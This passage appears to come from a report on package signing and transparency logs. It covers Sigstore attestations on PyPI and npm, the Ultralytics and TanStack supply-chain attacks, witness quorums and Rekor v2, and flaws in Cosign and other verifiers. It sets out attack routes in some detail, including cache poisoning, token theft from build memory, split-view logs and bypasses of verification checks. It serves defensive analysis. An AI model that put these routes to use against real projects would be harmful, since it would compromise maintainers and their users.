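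It would not expose a thief who had stolen an authorised developer's login, because the list would not change. Merrill and colleagues assume that attackers do not have that login, and Speranza does not aim to detect a compromise of the certificate authority or identity provider. It does let outsiders see that the same unnamed person signed several versions of one package. If the repository also logged every signature under the package's name, the oceanographers could watch for releases of their tide-gauge package without publishing their addresses. They would have to trust the certificate authority and the repository with their identities, and know every package that their accounts could sign.

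## Package registries adopt Sigstore and attackers test it, 2023–2026

Most programmers get open-source packages from a registry, a website that stores published versions for anyone to download. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI, the Python Package Index, for Python. A registry can introduce signing to thousands of projects at once, including many whose maintainers would not have set it up themselves. npm added attestations based on Sigstore in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026). Since then, attackers have published malicious packages both with and without valid attestations.

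### How a package gets its attestation

Suppose the three oceanographers publish their tide-gauge package on PyPI. Under trusted publishing, they tell PyPI which GitHub repository and workflow may release it. The workflow can then upload new versions without a password or an API token, a long-lived secret that lets a program act for an account. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that the workflow's identity is also used for signing. The workflow signs an attestation about the package file with Sigstore, then uploads both to PyPI. PyPI checks that the attestation is valid and that the identity in it is one of the package's trusted publishers. It also requires proof that the matching entries are in both Rekor and Fulcio's certificate log.

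PyPI rejects an attestation that fails these checks. It used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which developers manage their own keys, but a review found that neither PyPI nor users could verify many of them. PyPI (2024) gives this as a reason for the new rule. Trail of Bits, which helped design the replacement, says in *Attestations* (2024) that most projects already using trusted publishing would not have to change anything.

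The basic attestation only shows that an authorised workflow published the file. A fuller kind, called provenance, also describes the build. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists the repository, commit, workflow details and Rekor entry date among its contents. npm's attestations contain similar links, and Steindler notes in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* that they also lead to the build logs. Anyone who finds a bad version of the tide-gauge package can look up the source code and workflow it supposedly came from.

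Sigstore announced when attestations became generally available on PyPI that projects using trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow produce them by default, but most Python packages still don't have them. In its review of 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation. Trusted publishers made just over 20% of uploads, so most files that could easily have had an attestation did. PyPI received about 3.9 million new files that year, which suggests that more than three million had no attestation. These figures count uploads, so the share among the packages people download could be quite different. For npm, InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes trusted publishing as optional and unevenly adopted.

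### A test of 25 package managers

PyPI checks a file when it arrives, so an intruder on PyPI's servers could still replace the tide-gauge package afterwards. The harbour would be safe only if its own software detected the change. In October 2026, Trail of Bits published a test of this kind of attack, *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026). It examined 25 package managers, the programs that download and install packages.

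Ryan put each package manager in a container, an isolated software environment, with a small sample project. Ryan set the container to trust the certificates of a program that handled all its network traffic, so the program could read and rewrite encrypted connections. When the package manager requested a popular package, the program inserted malicious code into the reply. The attack succeeded if the sample project ran this code. Ryan assumed the attacker controlled every public-facing server but had not reached any private signing keys stored elsewhere.

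The first results concern hashes. Many package managers keep a lockfile, which lists the exact package versions a project uses, often with their hashes. Ryan tested each program with and without a lockfile.

| What the package manager needed to detect the altered package | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Go, vcpkg |
| A lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
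| A lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
| No protection from a lockfile, or no applicable lockfile | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

A lockfile only helps if somebody made it before the attack, so it cannot protect a first installation.

Signatures could fill that gap, but only one program checked them by default.

| Does the package manager verify signatures? | Package managers |
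|---|---|
| Yes, by default | Go |
| Only if the user configures it | Bundler, Gem, Gradle, Maven, npm, NuGet |
| No, because the verification code is missing or incomplete | Bun, cpanminus, Pip, pnpm, Poetry, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, uv, Yarn |
| No, because there are no signatures to verify | Cargo, CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, Conda, Pub, R, SwiftPM, vcpkg |

Go checks the signature on its checksum database, but that signature doesn't identify a module's author. Pip, the standard installer for Python, doesn't check PyPI's attestations, and the npm client checks signatures only if the user configures it to. If the harbour runs an ordinary install command, neither an attestation from the oceanographers nor Rekor protects it.

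Ryan followed beginners' guides to set up the projects, used the latest versions with their default settings, and warns that the results apply to those particular configurations. The results also provide little information about stolen accounts and compromised workflows, which Ryan calls common. Ryan worries that attackers will turn to the registries if developers become harder to attack.

### What an unchecked signature is worth

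Gaynor argues in *Signatures are like backups* that a signature nobody verifies guarantees nothing, like a backup nobody has tried to restore. That is true at the moment of installation, but an investigator can still verify an old signature after an attack. Rekor keeps the entry even if the registry has deleted the package.

Unlike the harbour, which has to decide whether to install a file, the investigator already knows that the file is bad and wants to find out how it got into the registry. A valid attestation points to a particular workflow and repository. If the project attests all its genuine releases, a missing attestation can be just as informative, because it suggests that the attacker published the file some other way. Only 17% of uploads carry attestations, so a missing one means nothing for most Python packages.

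### Ultralytics, December 2024

In early December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python machine-learning library, on PyPI in two rounds. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators told the rounds apart.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came first. Their valid attestations and the entries in Sigstore's logs showed that the project's usual GitHub workflow had published them, which ruled out a stolen API token for this round. The malicious code had to be in the source repository already or to have entered during the build, so investigators had far fewer places to search. They later traced it to the workflow's cache, where GitHub keeps files between runs to speed up builds. The attacker had planted files there, and the release workflow used them.

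The second round, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed about 36 hours later, according to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. These versions downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner. They had no attestations and no corresponding activity in the source repository. The attacker had published them with an API token that nobody had revoked and that was still available to the workflow. The token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

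Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, wrote that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket reported that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the system, disagreed and pointed to the valid attestations. Woodruff was right about the first round, in which the signing system worked as designed, correctly recording that the project's own workflow had published the files. In the second round the attacker avoided signing without having to break the system, because PyPI allows unsigned uploads.

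PyPI says the logs helped people audit the attack during and after it, but does not claim that they revealed it. A monitor such as rekor-monitor, watching for the workflow's identity, would have reported the first two versions, though they would have looked like ordinary releases. It would have missed the other two because they were not in the log. An installer that required an attestation from the usual workflow would have accepted the first two and rejected the last two. PyPI expects future tools to record where a package normally comes from, so that a missing attestation becomes obvious at installation.

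### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in six minutes, all with valid attestations. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote that day.

The attacker got in through a pull request, a proposed change to the code that anyone can submit. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built each pull request to measure its effect on the libraries' size. It ran this unreviewed code with access to the main repository's cache. At 11:11 UTC, the workflow ran the attacker's code, which put altered files in the cache under the name the release workflow would look for. Twenty minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

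At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, and the malware in them searched the memory of GitHub's machine for the workflow's OIDC token. The malware used the token to publish the first malicious versions directly to npm at 19:20. It also broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and failed. Another accepted change meanwhile started a second run, which produced a second malicious version of each package at 19:26.

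GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that npm accepted the malicious uploads under TanStack's legitimate trusted publishing arrangement. No one had stolen an npm password or token. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the malware also included code to get certificates from Fulcio and use Rekor. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a rule that accepted only that workflow would have accepted every malicious version.

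Installing one of these packages ran a program that collected passwords and keys from the computer. The program then tried to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit on the first day. An outside investigation that began on 1 June found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

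### Who noticed

The first alarm came from a researcher outside TanStack, who posted a full analysis on the project's GitHub page and told npm at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. The postmortem's summary gives a shorter time of 20 minutes and credits Ashish Kurmi of the security firm StepSecurity, but its timeline lists a different person as the author of the post. Kurmi says the firm's automated scanner for malicious packages detected the attack. Neither account suggests that anyone found it by reading Sigstore's logs.

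TanStack lists its lack of internal alerts among its failures. It also thinks it was lucky, because an attacker who had not broken the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) highlights the same point.

An hourly run of rekor-monitor, if it started on the hour, would have begun at 20:00, ten minutes after the researcher's post. A monitor that read the log continuously could have sent an alert within a few minutes, but the entries showed the right workflow on the right branch, so a busy maintainer might well have taken them for normal releases.

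Each attestation identified the workflow run that had produced it, and GitHub's records showed that both runs had failed. A failed run should not publish anything. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, suggests an alert for this case. It estimates that the alert would have exposed the attack within minutes and says it could have shortened users' exposure by hours. The second claim seems optimistic, since the outside report came within half an hour and most of the remaining delay was in removing the packages. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it, so TanStack began marking the 84 versions as unsafe at about 21:00 but had to wait for npm's staff to delete them.

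### Why the attestations were valid

The SLSA project disputes Kurmi's report that the malicious packages had attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. If the report were right, the attack would suggest that a strict standard had failed. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and provides an authenticated record of it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent one build from influencing another, for example through a shared cache, and to keep signing credentials out of reach of the build's own code. The TanStack attacker planted files in a shared cache and took a token from memory, so the build met neither Level 3 requirement. The project puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2.

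Level 2 still helps against an attacker who has not got into the workflow. Such an attacker can sign and publish a package with a similar name, but cannot sign as TanStack's repository. Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache. A project on GitHub can reach Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow written by others, but it must then trust whoever controls that workflow. The SLSA project acknowledges that its standard does not cover the unsafe handling of pull requests, even at Level 3, and that an attestation cannot show whether the code that ran was the code the developers intended to run.

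An independent rebuild could have revealed the tampering. Kurmi compared a clean version of one TanStack package with a malicious one and found that the compressed file had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes, mostly because of a large extra file that the normal build would have left out. Rebuilding the same source code on another machine, without the poisoned cache, would have produced a package without that file. This check requires reproducible builds, as Hof and Carle's log for Debian did.

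### Later attacks, with and without attestations

Attackers have since used other projects' publishing workflows. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another JavaScript package in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described another such package in September. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a weakness in npm's trusted publishing itself, which affected packages with about 10 million downloads.

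A simpler attack on Axios, another JavaScript package, resembled the second round of the Ultralytics attack. According to *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on the anonymous blog AutoDoc, the attacker used a stolen token to publish malicious versions by hand, without the provenance that genuine releases normally had. The table shows how two possible defences would have fared in each case.

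| Malicious versions | Valid attestations? | Would an installer that required the usual workflow's attestation reject them? | Would a monitor watching the workflow's identity report them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Yes | No | Yes, but they would look like ordinary releases |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | No | Yes | No |
| TanStack, 84 versions | Yes | No | Yes, and the run records would show failures |
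| Axios | No | Yes | No |

The logs helped investigators at Ultralytics, and TanStack's attestations identified the workflow runs behind the malicious packages. There is no sign that either attack was first detected through a log, as Symantec's test certificate was in 2015. At TanStack, nobody was monitoring the log, and the false entries looked almost the same as the real ones.

### GitHub's preventive measures

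GitHub, which owns npm, spent the spring and summer of 2026 trying to make these attacks harder. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, July 2026) lists the changes, and InfoQ summarised them and noted which apply automatically. The table compares each change with the TanStack attack.

| Measure | How it takes effect | Likely effect on an attack like TanStack's |
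|---|---|---|
| GitHub's standard checkout step no longer fetches outsiders' code in commonly exploited kinds of workflow | Automatic, unless a team opts out | Blocks the attacker's pull request from running its code with access to the main repository |
| Workflow runs with untrusted triggers can read the shared cache but not write to it | Automatic | Blocks the poisoning of the cache |
| Administrators can restrict who may start workflows and how | Optional | Could block the pull request, depending on the rules |
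| Staged publishing holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step | Optional | Prevents the stolen token from releasing anything by itself |
| A firewall records workflows' outgoing network connections | Technical preview | Might reveal the malware sending out stolen passwords |
| npm version 12 disables installation scripts and dependencies fetched from outside web addresses | Automatic after an upgrade | Prevents the malware from running during installation |
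| Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, waits three days before proposing a new version | Automatic | Gives others time to find the malware first |
| The accounts behind the most widely used packages become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | Automatic | None, because the attacker took over no npm account |

GitHub also recommends removing long-lived credentials from workflows, which it considers the single most effective step. Doing so would have prevented the second round of the attack on Ultralytics. None of these measures requires users' software to check an attestation or anyone to read a log.

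The 72-hour restriction drew the most argument on Hacker News. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) explains that npm also sends a warning to the account's old email address, to guard against attackers who take over an account, change its address and then publish malware. One commenter thought three days too short, since maintainers travel and fall ill. Another described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author, which an attacker could have used to reset the password and send code to about 70,000 companies. The delay would not have helped, and any warning to the old address would have gone to the attacker.

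That commenter wanted npm to let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. A third commenter replied that Linux distributions are safer because fewer people can publish and updates take longer, and that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages too. The TanStack case supports the last point for keys or tokens that the workflow can use, but malware on GitHub's machine couldn't reach a key on the author's own laptop. Staged publishing gives similar protection by making a maintainer log in separately to approve each release. This takes maintainers a little work every time, and InfoQ points out that GitHub has left this stronger protection optional while making the more moderate ones automatic.

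### Signing for the bad days

Nesbitt published his defence of signing less than two weeks after the TanStack attack. He concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds some processing time and a few lines of configuration, with little visible benefit. He argues that the benefit comes when someone breaks into a build server or replaces a file on a download site, because signing can then allow software to refuse the file and spare the company a public apology.

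TanStack had such a day, and its signatures passed verification. Nesbitt's argument is stronger when applied to in-toto, a system that signs each step of a release separately. The project's owner first signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys allowed to perform each one, and the files that each step may take from the one before. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. Before installing the package, the user's software checks that the records form an unbroken chain from the source code to the finished file.

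Nesbitt's example is xz, a compression tool that one of its own maintainers backdoored. The malicious code was in the released archive but not in the public source repository. A layout could have required the two to match, and the release would have failed the check even though a trusted maintainer had made it. A layout can also require two independent parties to build the same source and get the same result. Under that requirement, the TanStack attacker would have had to compromise both builds in the same way.

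But a project has to write the layout before the attack, and users' software has to enforce it. Maintainers who have never dealt with an attack see only the extra work. The attestations on npm and PyPI require much less work from maintainers, which is probably why hundreds of thousands of files now have them. They also give investigators useful evidence, even if no installer ever checked them.

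## Witnesses and Rekor v2, keeping the log operator honest, 2025–2026

Sigstore runs Rekor and holds the key that signs its checkpoints, so a dishonest employee, or an intruder who stole that key, could show different people different logs. Someone investigating a malicious package by searching Rekor could then see a different log from the one the victim's software used.

### One log, two versions

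Suppose the thief who signed the altered forecasting model also controls Rekor. Everyone has the same log up to its millionth entry. The thief then prepares two versions of the next entry. Version A, shown only to the harbour, is the signature on the altered model. Version B, shown to everyone else, is another developer's routine signature. The thief signs a checkpoint for each version.

The harbour's software receives an inclusion proof for the altered model, computes the root and finds that it matches the checkpoint for version A. If the software has saved an earlier checkpoint, it can also confirm that version A contains all the older entries. The team's monitor does the same with version B, reads every new entry and finds nothing in the team's name. A consistency proof between the two versions is impossible, but nobody asks for one because nobody has both checkpoints. *Witness* (2025),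 the guide to a program for running witnesses, defines a split view as two versions of a log, neither of which is the beginning of the other.

### Why users don't compare checkpoints

The designers of Certificate Transparency had expected gossip, an exchange of checkpoints that could expose a split view. Sigsum (2022) points out that without gossip, people have to trust the log's operator and trust that the log's key is safe. But gossip is hard to add to software already in use.

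To compare checkpoints, the harbour's software would need another party to contact and an extra network connection each time it checked a file. An attacker who controls the harbour's network could block that connection. If the software then installed the file anyway, the comparison would give no protection, but if it refused, any ordinary outage would stop installations. A Sigstore bundle can contain the checkpoint from when the file was signed, so sharing that checkpoint would also reduce privacy by revealing roughly when the developer signed the file, which helps narrow down which file it was.

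Sigsum avoids the extra connection through what Sigsum calls proactive gossip, in which witnesses compare checkpoints before the signer publishes the file.

### How a witness countersigns

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a shared specification for logs and witnesses, sets out the exchange. In outline, the protocol works like this.

1. The log's server sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness countersigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
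2. The witness checks the operator's signature, using a public key from its own list of logs. It turns away any log that isn't on the list.
3. It compares the stated old size with its own records. If they differ, it replies with the right size so that the server can try again.
4. It checks the consistency proof against the root hash it saved last time. If the log has not grown, the two root hashes must be identical.
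5. It saves the new checkpoint.
6. It signs the checkpoint together with the current time, and returns this countersignature to the server.

The server collects countersignatures from several witnesses and gives them to the signer with the inclusion proof. The harbour's software can check both offline if it already has the witnesses' public keys.

If the thief sends version A to an honest witness, the witness saves it. If the thief later sends version B, the witness refuses to cosign it because no valid consistency proof links the two versions. The witness may keep the rejected checkpoint, since the operator's signature on it could be evidence of misconduct.

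The witness has to finish step 5 before step 6, and it must not let two requests overlap. Suppose requests for checkpoints of 100 and 110 entries arrive together. A badly written program might check the first, check and save the second, and then save the first. It would have countersigned 110 entries, but its saved checkpoint would cover only 100, so the operator could replace the last ten and get a second countersignature.

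A witness keeps only one checkpoint per log, and a consistency proof has at most 63 hashes, or about two kilobytes. The witness never reads the log's entries, so the team still needs a monitor to check them.

### How many witnesses an attacker needs

Suppose there are n witnesses and a quorum rule under which verifiers accept a checkpoint only if at least k witnesses have countersigned it. Two conflicting checkpoints for the same log size then need at least 2k countersignatures in total. If each witness signed only one of them, there would be at most n countersignatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does.

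If each version needs countersignatures from 3 of 5 witnesses, the two versions need six in total, so the thief must control at least one witness that will sign both. One is enough if the thief sends version A to two of the honest witnesses and version B to the other two. If the rule is 7 of 10, the two versions need 14 countersignatures, so the thief must control at least four witnesses and can send each version to three of the other six.

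| Quorum rule | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses that can be offline without stopping the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring countersignatures from two of five witnesses gives no protection, because two separate pairs of honest witnesses can each countersign a different version of the log. Requiring all five gives the most protection, but then a single broken server stops everyone from getting a complete set.

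This arithmetic assumes that the monitor also applies the quorum rule. If it doesn't, the thief can get honest witnesses to countersign version A and give the monitor version B with no countersignatures. Sigsum's unfinished monitor has this weakness. A monitor can also be stricter than the users. If the harbour requires three of five witnesses and the monitor requires all five, the two versions need eight countersignatures, so the thief must control three witnesses.

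Even honest witnesses can't stop a log operator from hiding new entries from a monitor. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the operator keeps only one log and the witnesses countersign every checkpoint, but the operator keeps sending the team's monitor an old one. The harbour accepts the newest checkpoint, which covers the thief's entry, while the log appears to the monitor to have stopped growing. The old checkpoint is genuine and consistent with the new one, so the two together don't prove misconduct.

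The design notes propose adding a time to each checkpoint so that a monitor can detect when a checkpoint is out of date. Witnesses now include the time in their countersignatures. A monitor that requires recent countersignatures from enough witnesses is much harder to deceive, because an honest witness that has signed a larger log will not later sign a smaller one. The protocol still does not specify how monitors should collect these countersignatures.

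### Separate witnesses, separate owners

If one company runs all four witnesses, the thief doesn't have to break into each one separately. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) gives a real example, a ready-made set of rules that Sigsum's tools have included since version 0.13.0. The rules list three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. These are separate companies with the same parent, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness and expects later sets of rules to improve on.

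The ArmoredWitness network has a similar problem. Volunteers around the world keep its 15 small hardware devices running, but transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts the network as a single "reputational unit" because one group at Google, TrustFabric, operates it. The volunteers can check the devices' software, since its source is public and every update is logged, but a quorum of eight devices still wouldn't provide eight independent checks. Witnesses with different owners can also fail together if they run the same program and it has a fault like the one with overlapping requests described above.

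*Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* proposes a different kind of witness. Its author wrote a program that submits Rekor's checkpoints and consistency proofs to a contract on Scroll, a network built on top of Ethereum. The article cites Ethereum's 1,060,822 validators, the participants that confirm its transactions, as a reason to trust the result. But one owner can run many validators, so there are fewer independent parties than validators.

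### What Rekor v2 changes for monitors

The original Rekor was poorly suited to witnesses because it replied to signers almost immediately, and collecting countersignatures takes time. In a mailing-list exchange published by Sigsum (2024), Blauzvern, the Sigstore maintainer, wanted to keep the delay as short as possible. A wait of about ten seconds would have been a breaking change, since existing programs might time out before Rekor replied. Sigsum's developers were planning rounds of five to ten seconds. Rekor v2, generally available since 10 October 2025, batches requests and takes a few seconds to reply, which allows time to collect countersignatures from witnesses.

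The redesign also changes how people read the log. The original Rekor kept its tree in a live database and computed each proof on request. Rekor v2 publishes the tree as tiles, which are static files containing blocks of hashes. The hashing is unchanged, but readers download the tiles they need and assemble the proofs themselves, as transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web caches can store and serve copies cheaply. Monitors benefit because they can download entries in bulk, as NVIDIA found with its AICR project.

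Rekor v2 returns an inclusion proof as soon as it accepts an entry, and Sigstore tells signers to keep the proof with the file. Rekor v2 doesn't return the signed promise of inclusion that verifiers could accept from the original log, so an intruder with Rekor v2's signing key would at least have to construct a false tree.

Users cannot search Rekor v2 by identity because Sigstore dropped the original log's search index, which it describes as a best-effort service. Sigstore plans a separate service with a verifiable index, which would let users check the search results. Until then, a developer whose account has been stolen cannot find the thief's signatures with a single query. The developer or someone else must read every entry in the log, which the improved rekor-monitor from Trail of Bits can do.

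Rekor v2 accepts only two types of entry, one for files and one for attestations. Sigstore removed nine others, including types for Java archives and several kinds of Linux package, so monitors have fewer formats to handle. According to Sigstore, newer signing programs use the file type for attestations as well, and send only a hash of the attestation. This allows much larger attestations, but the log no longer stores them. The oceanographers can therefore learn from an alert that somebody signed an attestation in their name, but not which file it describes, and they may never find out if the thief gave it only to the harbour.

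Sigstore replaces the v2 log about every six months. Each time, a monitor has to finish reading the old log and then start from the new one's first entry. No consistency proof connects the two logs, because they are separate trees. Users' software needs the new log's key and also the old logs' keys, to check earlier signatures. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, TUF distributes them all. Witnesses must also add the new log to their lists before they can countersign it.

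### Time from a separate service

Rekor v2 no longer supplies the signed time that verifiers compare with the certificate's dates. The signer instead gets it from a timestamp authority, a service that signs a statement that a signature existed at a given time, and includes this statement in the bundle. NVIDIA set up AICR's signing tool to stop if no timestamp authority is available, because nobody could verify the resulting bundle.

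The verifier must check that someone it trusts has signed the time. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers choose the time.

With Rekor v2, controlling the log is no longer enough to make an expired certificate look valid. A thief who recovered one of the team's discarded keys would also need a false timestamp from a timestamp authority. Sigstore runs a public timestamp authority, so one intruder might still compromise both services, but signers can choose an authority run by someone else if their users' software trusts it.

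A monitor no longer gets a signed time with each entry. It can still estimate the signing time from the certificate, which is valid for only ten minutes, and from the checkpoints it saved before and after the entry appeared.

### The original log stays the default

Most of these changes do not yet affect ordinary users. Sigstore intended to switch everyone to Rekor v2, and in early 2026 OpenSSF still expected the switch "in the coming months". Sigstore has since decided to keep the original log as the default for the foreseeable future. Moving to v2 would break some existing software, as will the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures, and the project hopes to avoid disrupting users twice.

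Projects can choose to use v2, and the current Sigstore programs for Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust can verify its entries. Sigstore has promised a year's notice before it stops accepting entries in the original log.

### Does anyone countersign Sigstore's log?

When Sigstore announced the first test version of Rekor v2 in April 2025, its *Rekor v2* listed witnessing as still to be implemented. At the general release in October, Sigstore said witnessing was coming "soon". Sigstore's release notes show that version 2.0.1 of the server software, published on 10 November 2025, enabled it.

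The witnessing software exists, but Sigstore does not appear to have announced that its public log uses it or to have named any witnesses. In its report for early 2026, OpenSSF says that development of Rekor v2 has finished and mentions better verifiability, but does not name any witnesses. NVIDIA lists integrated witnessing among the new log's features, also without naming witnesses. Anyone who signs a file with Rekor v2 can check the checkpoint for witness countersignatures, each of which appears as an extra line below the log's own signature.

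Outsiders have witnessed the original Rekor. Sigstore recommends OmniWitness to people who want to audit it. This program from the TrustFabric group can also follow Go's checksum database and several other logs. Each participant can confirm that the log it sees has only grown. But the original Rekor replies to signers without waiting for witnesses' countersignatures, so the harbour's software won't find them in the bundle.

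Sigstore's verification programs do not appear to reject checkpoints that lack countersignatures. Several could verify Rekor v2 entries in October 2025, a month before the server could collect countersignatures. To enforce a quorum, the programs would need a list of witnesses, their public keys and the minimum number of countersignatures, k. TUF could distribute these as it does the logs' keys. The programs would also have to exempt older bundles, or millions of genuine signatures would fail verification.

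Sigstore would need reliable witnesses before it could make such a rule compulsory, because signers would be unable to proceed whenever too few witnesses responded. transparency.dev lists Google's test witnesses but says Google's production witness is still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* offers a witness from a different operator for staging, the last stage before production, and warns users to expect bugs. IPng Networks runs two more, one for testing and one for staging.

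Sigsum's verifier already enforces a quorum. The developers of age, a file-encryption tool, publish Sigsum proofs with their releases. For version 1.2.1, they told users to require countersignatures from two named witnesses, so a split view would have needed the help of both. Version 1.3.1 instead uses the ready-made rules with the three related companies. The verifier will reject a release that lacks the required countersignatures, but only if the user chooses to run it.

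For now, a thief with Rekor's key could show the harbour a private version of the log without any witness's help. The harbour's best protection is to keep the bundle for every file it installs. If it later suspects the forecasting model, it can send the model's bundle to the oceanographers, who can check for the entry in their own copy of the log.

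## Flaws in signing and verification software, 2022–2026

Even an accurate and complete log can fail to expose an unauthorised signature if the software verifying that signature skips a check. Between 2022 and 2026, developers and security researchers found several such flaws in Sigstore's own programs. The most serious would have let someone who had stolen a publisher's login pass verification without creating the log entry that the publisher's monitor was looking for.

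### A log entry for the wrong signature

Until January 2026, Cosign under some settings did not check that a bundle's log entry matched the signature and file that came with it. It still checked Rekor's signature on the entry, so the entry had to be genuine, but it could be about any file. NVD's *CVE-2026-22703*, a record in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that someone who had compromised a signer's identity or key could build a valid bundle around an arbitrary entry, leaving the signer unable to audit the signing.

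Suppose a thief uses the team's token to get a certificate and signs an altered forecasting model. The thief doesn't log the signature, but puts a stranger's log entry in the bundle instead. Cosign accepts the file because the signature matches the model, the certificate names the team and the log entry is genuine. The team's monitor raises no alert because the entry names the stranger.

Cosign also checked whether the certificate was valid at the entry's timestamp, so the thief would have needed an entry from the ten minutes when it was valid. Such an entry would have been easy to find, since Rekor gained about 18,000 entries every ten minutes at its rate in one week of late 2025.

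The thief would still have left one trace, a certificate in Fulcio's certificate log that the team hadn't requested. The team could have found that certificate, but not the hash of the altered model. Signers who use their own long-lived key have no Fulcio certificate, so a thief who stole such a key could have avoided both logs.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026), the flaw affected users whose copy of Cosign got Rekor's public key through TUF or from a file of trusted keys, as Cosign 2 did by default. Cosign 3 was safe with its default settings but vulnerable with some other combinations. Version 1 was unaffected, according to Docker Scout's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2026-22703*. Users could protect themselves by giving Cosign the log's key by hand or by upgrading to version 2.6.2 or 3.0.4.

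The advisory rates the flaw as medium, 5.5 out of 10. That is probably too low for anyone relying on Rekor to detect stolen identities or keys. An attacker needed one of these to exploit the flaw, which would normally make it less serious, but a transparency log is meant to expose such thefts.

### An old fault returns

Sigstore's developers had fixed the same fault in Cosign 1.12.0 in September 2022, according to *GHSA-8GW7-4J42-W388* (2022), GCVE's public copy of that year's advisory.

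The same release fixed three other faults in the command for checking ordinary files. In one, Cosign could ignore the identity the user had specified. If the harbour supplied a bundle and specified the team's email address as the signer's identity, Cosign would accept a certificate in anyone's name, including an attacker's. The team's monitor would not report a certificate in the attacker's name.

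The remaining two faults made Cosign report success despite invalid evidence. When a bundle's log entry was invalid, Cosign was supposed to request proof from Rekor instead, but unless the user had enabled an experimental setting, it stopped early and reported success. It also reported success when an entry it fetched from Rekor was invalid. The advisory's workaround for the mismatched entries was to give Cosign the signature and certificate separately so that it would fetch the entry itself, but the advisory warned that this could expose users to the second fault.

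The comparison later disappeared again when developers reorganised the code without intending to change what it did. Honest users had no way to notice, because a genuine bundle passes whether or not the software makes the comparison. The developers have added a test to catch the fault if it returns.

### Other clients, other omissions

Sigstore lists clients (programs and code libraries for signing and verification) in Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Rust. Each client has to implement the verification checks separately, so each can have its own flaws.

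OSV's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the Ruby client compared a file's hash with the hash in its attestation but returned success even when they differed. An attacker could therefore take the attestation from the oceanographers' real package and put it beside an altered one, without needing their login. Nobody had made an unauthorised signature, so a monitor would find no false entry in either log.

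Several clients mishandled timestamps. The flaw in the JavaScript client let attackers choose the signing time because, according to GitLab, an inclusion proof doesn't cover the time written next to it. Rekor's signed entry timestamp does cover that time, but some older bundles could omit the timestamp, and the client accepted the unsigned time anyway. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923* describes a flaw in how the Python client checked a log entry's time, which version 3.6.0 fixed. The advisory notes that an attacker who uploaded a new entry to use its time would fail the check and leave a record for auditors.

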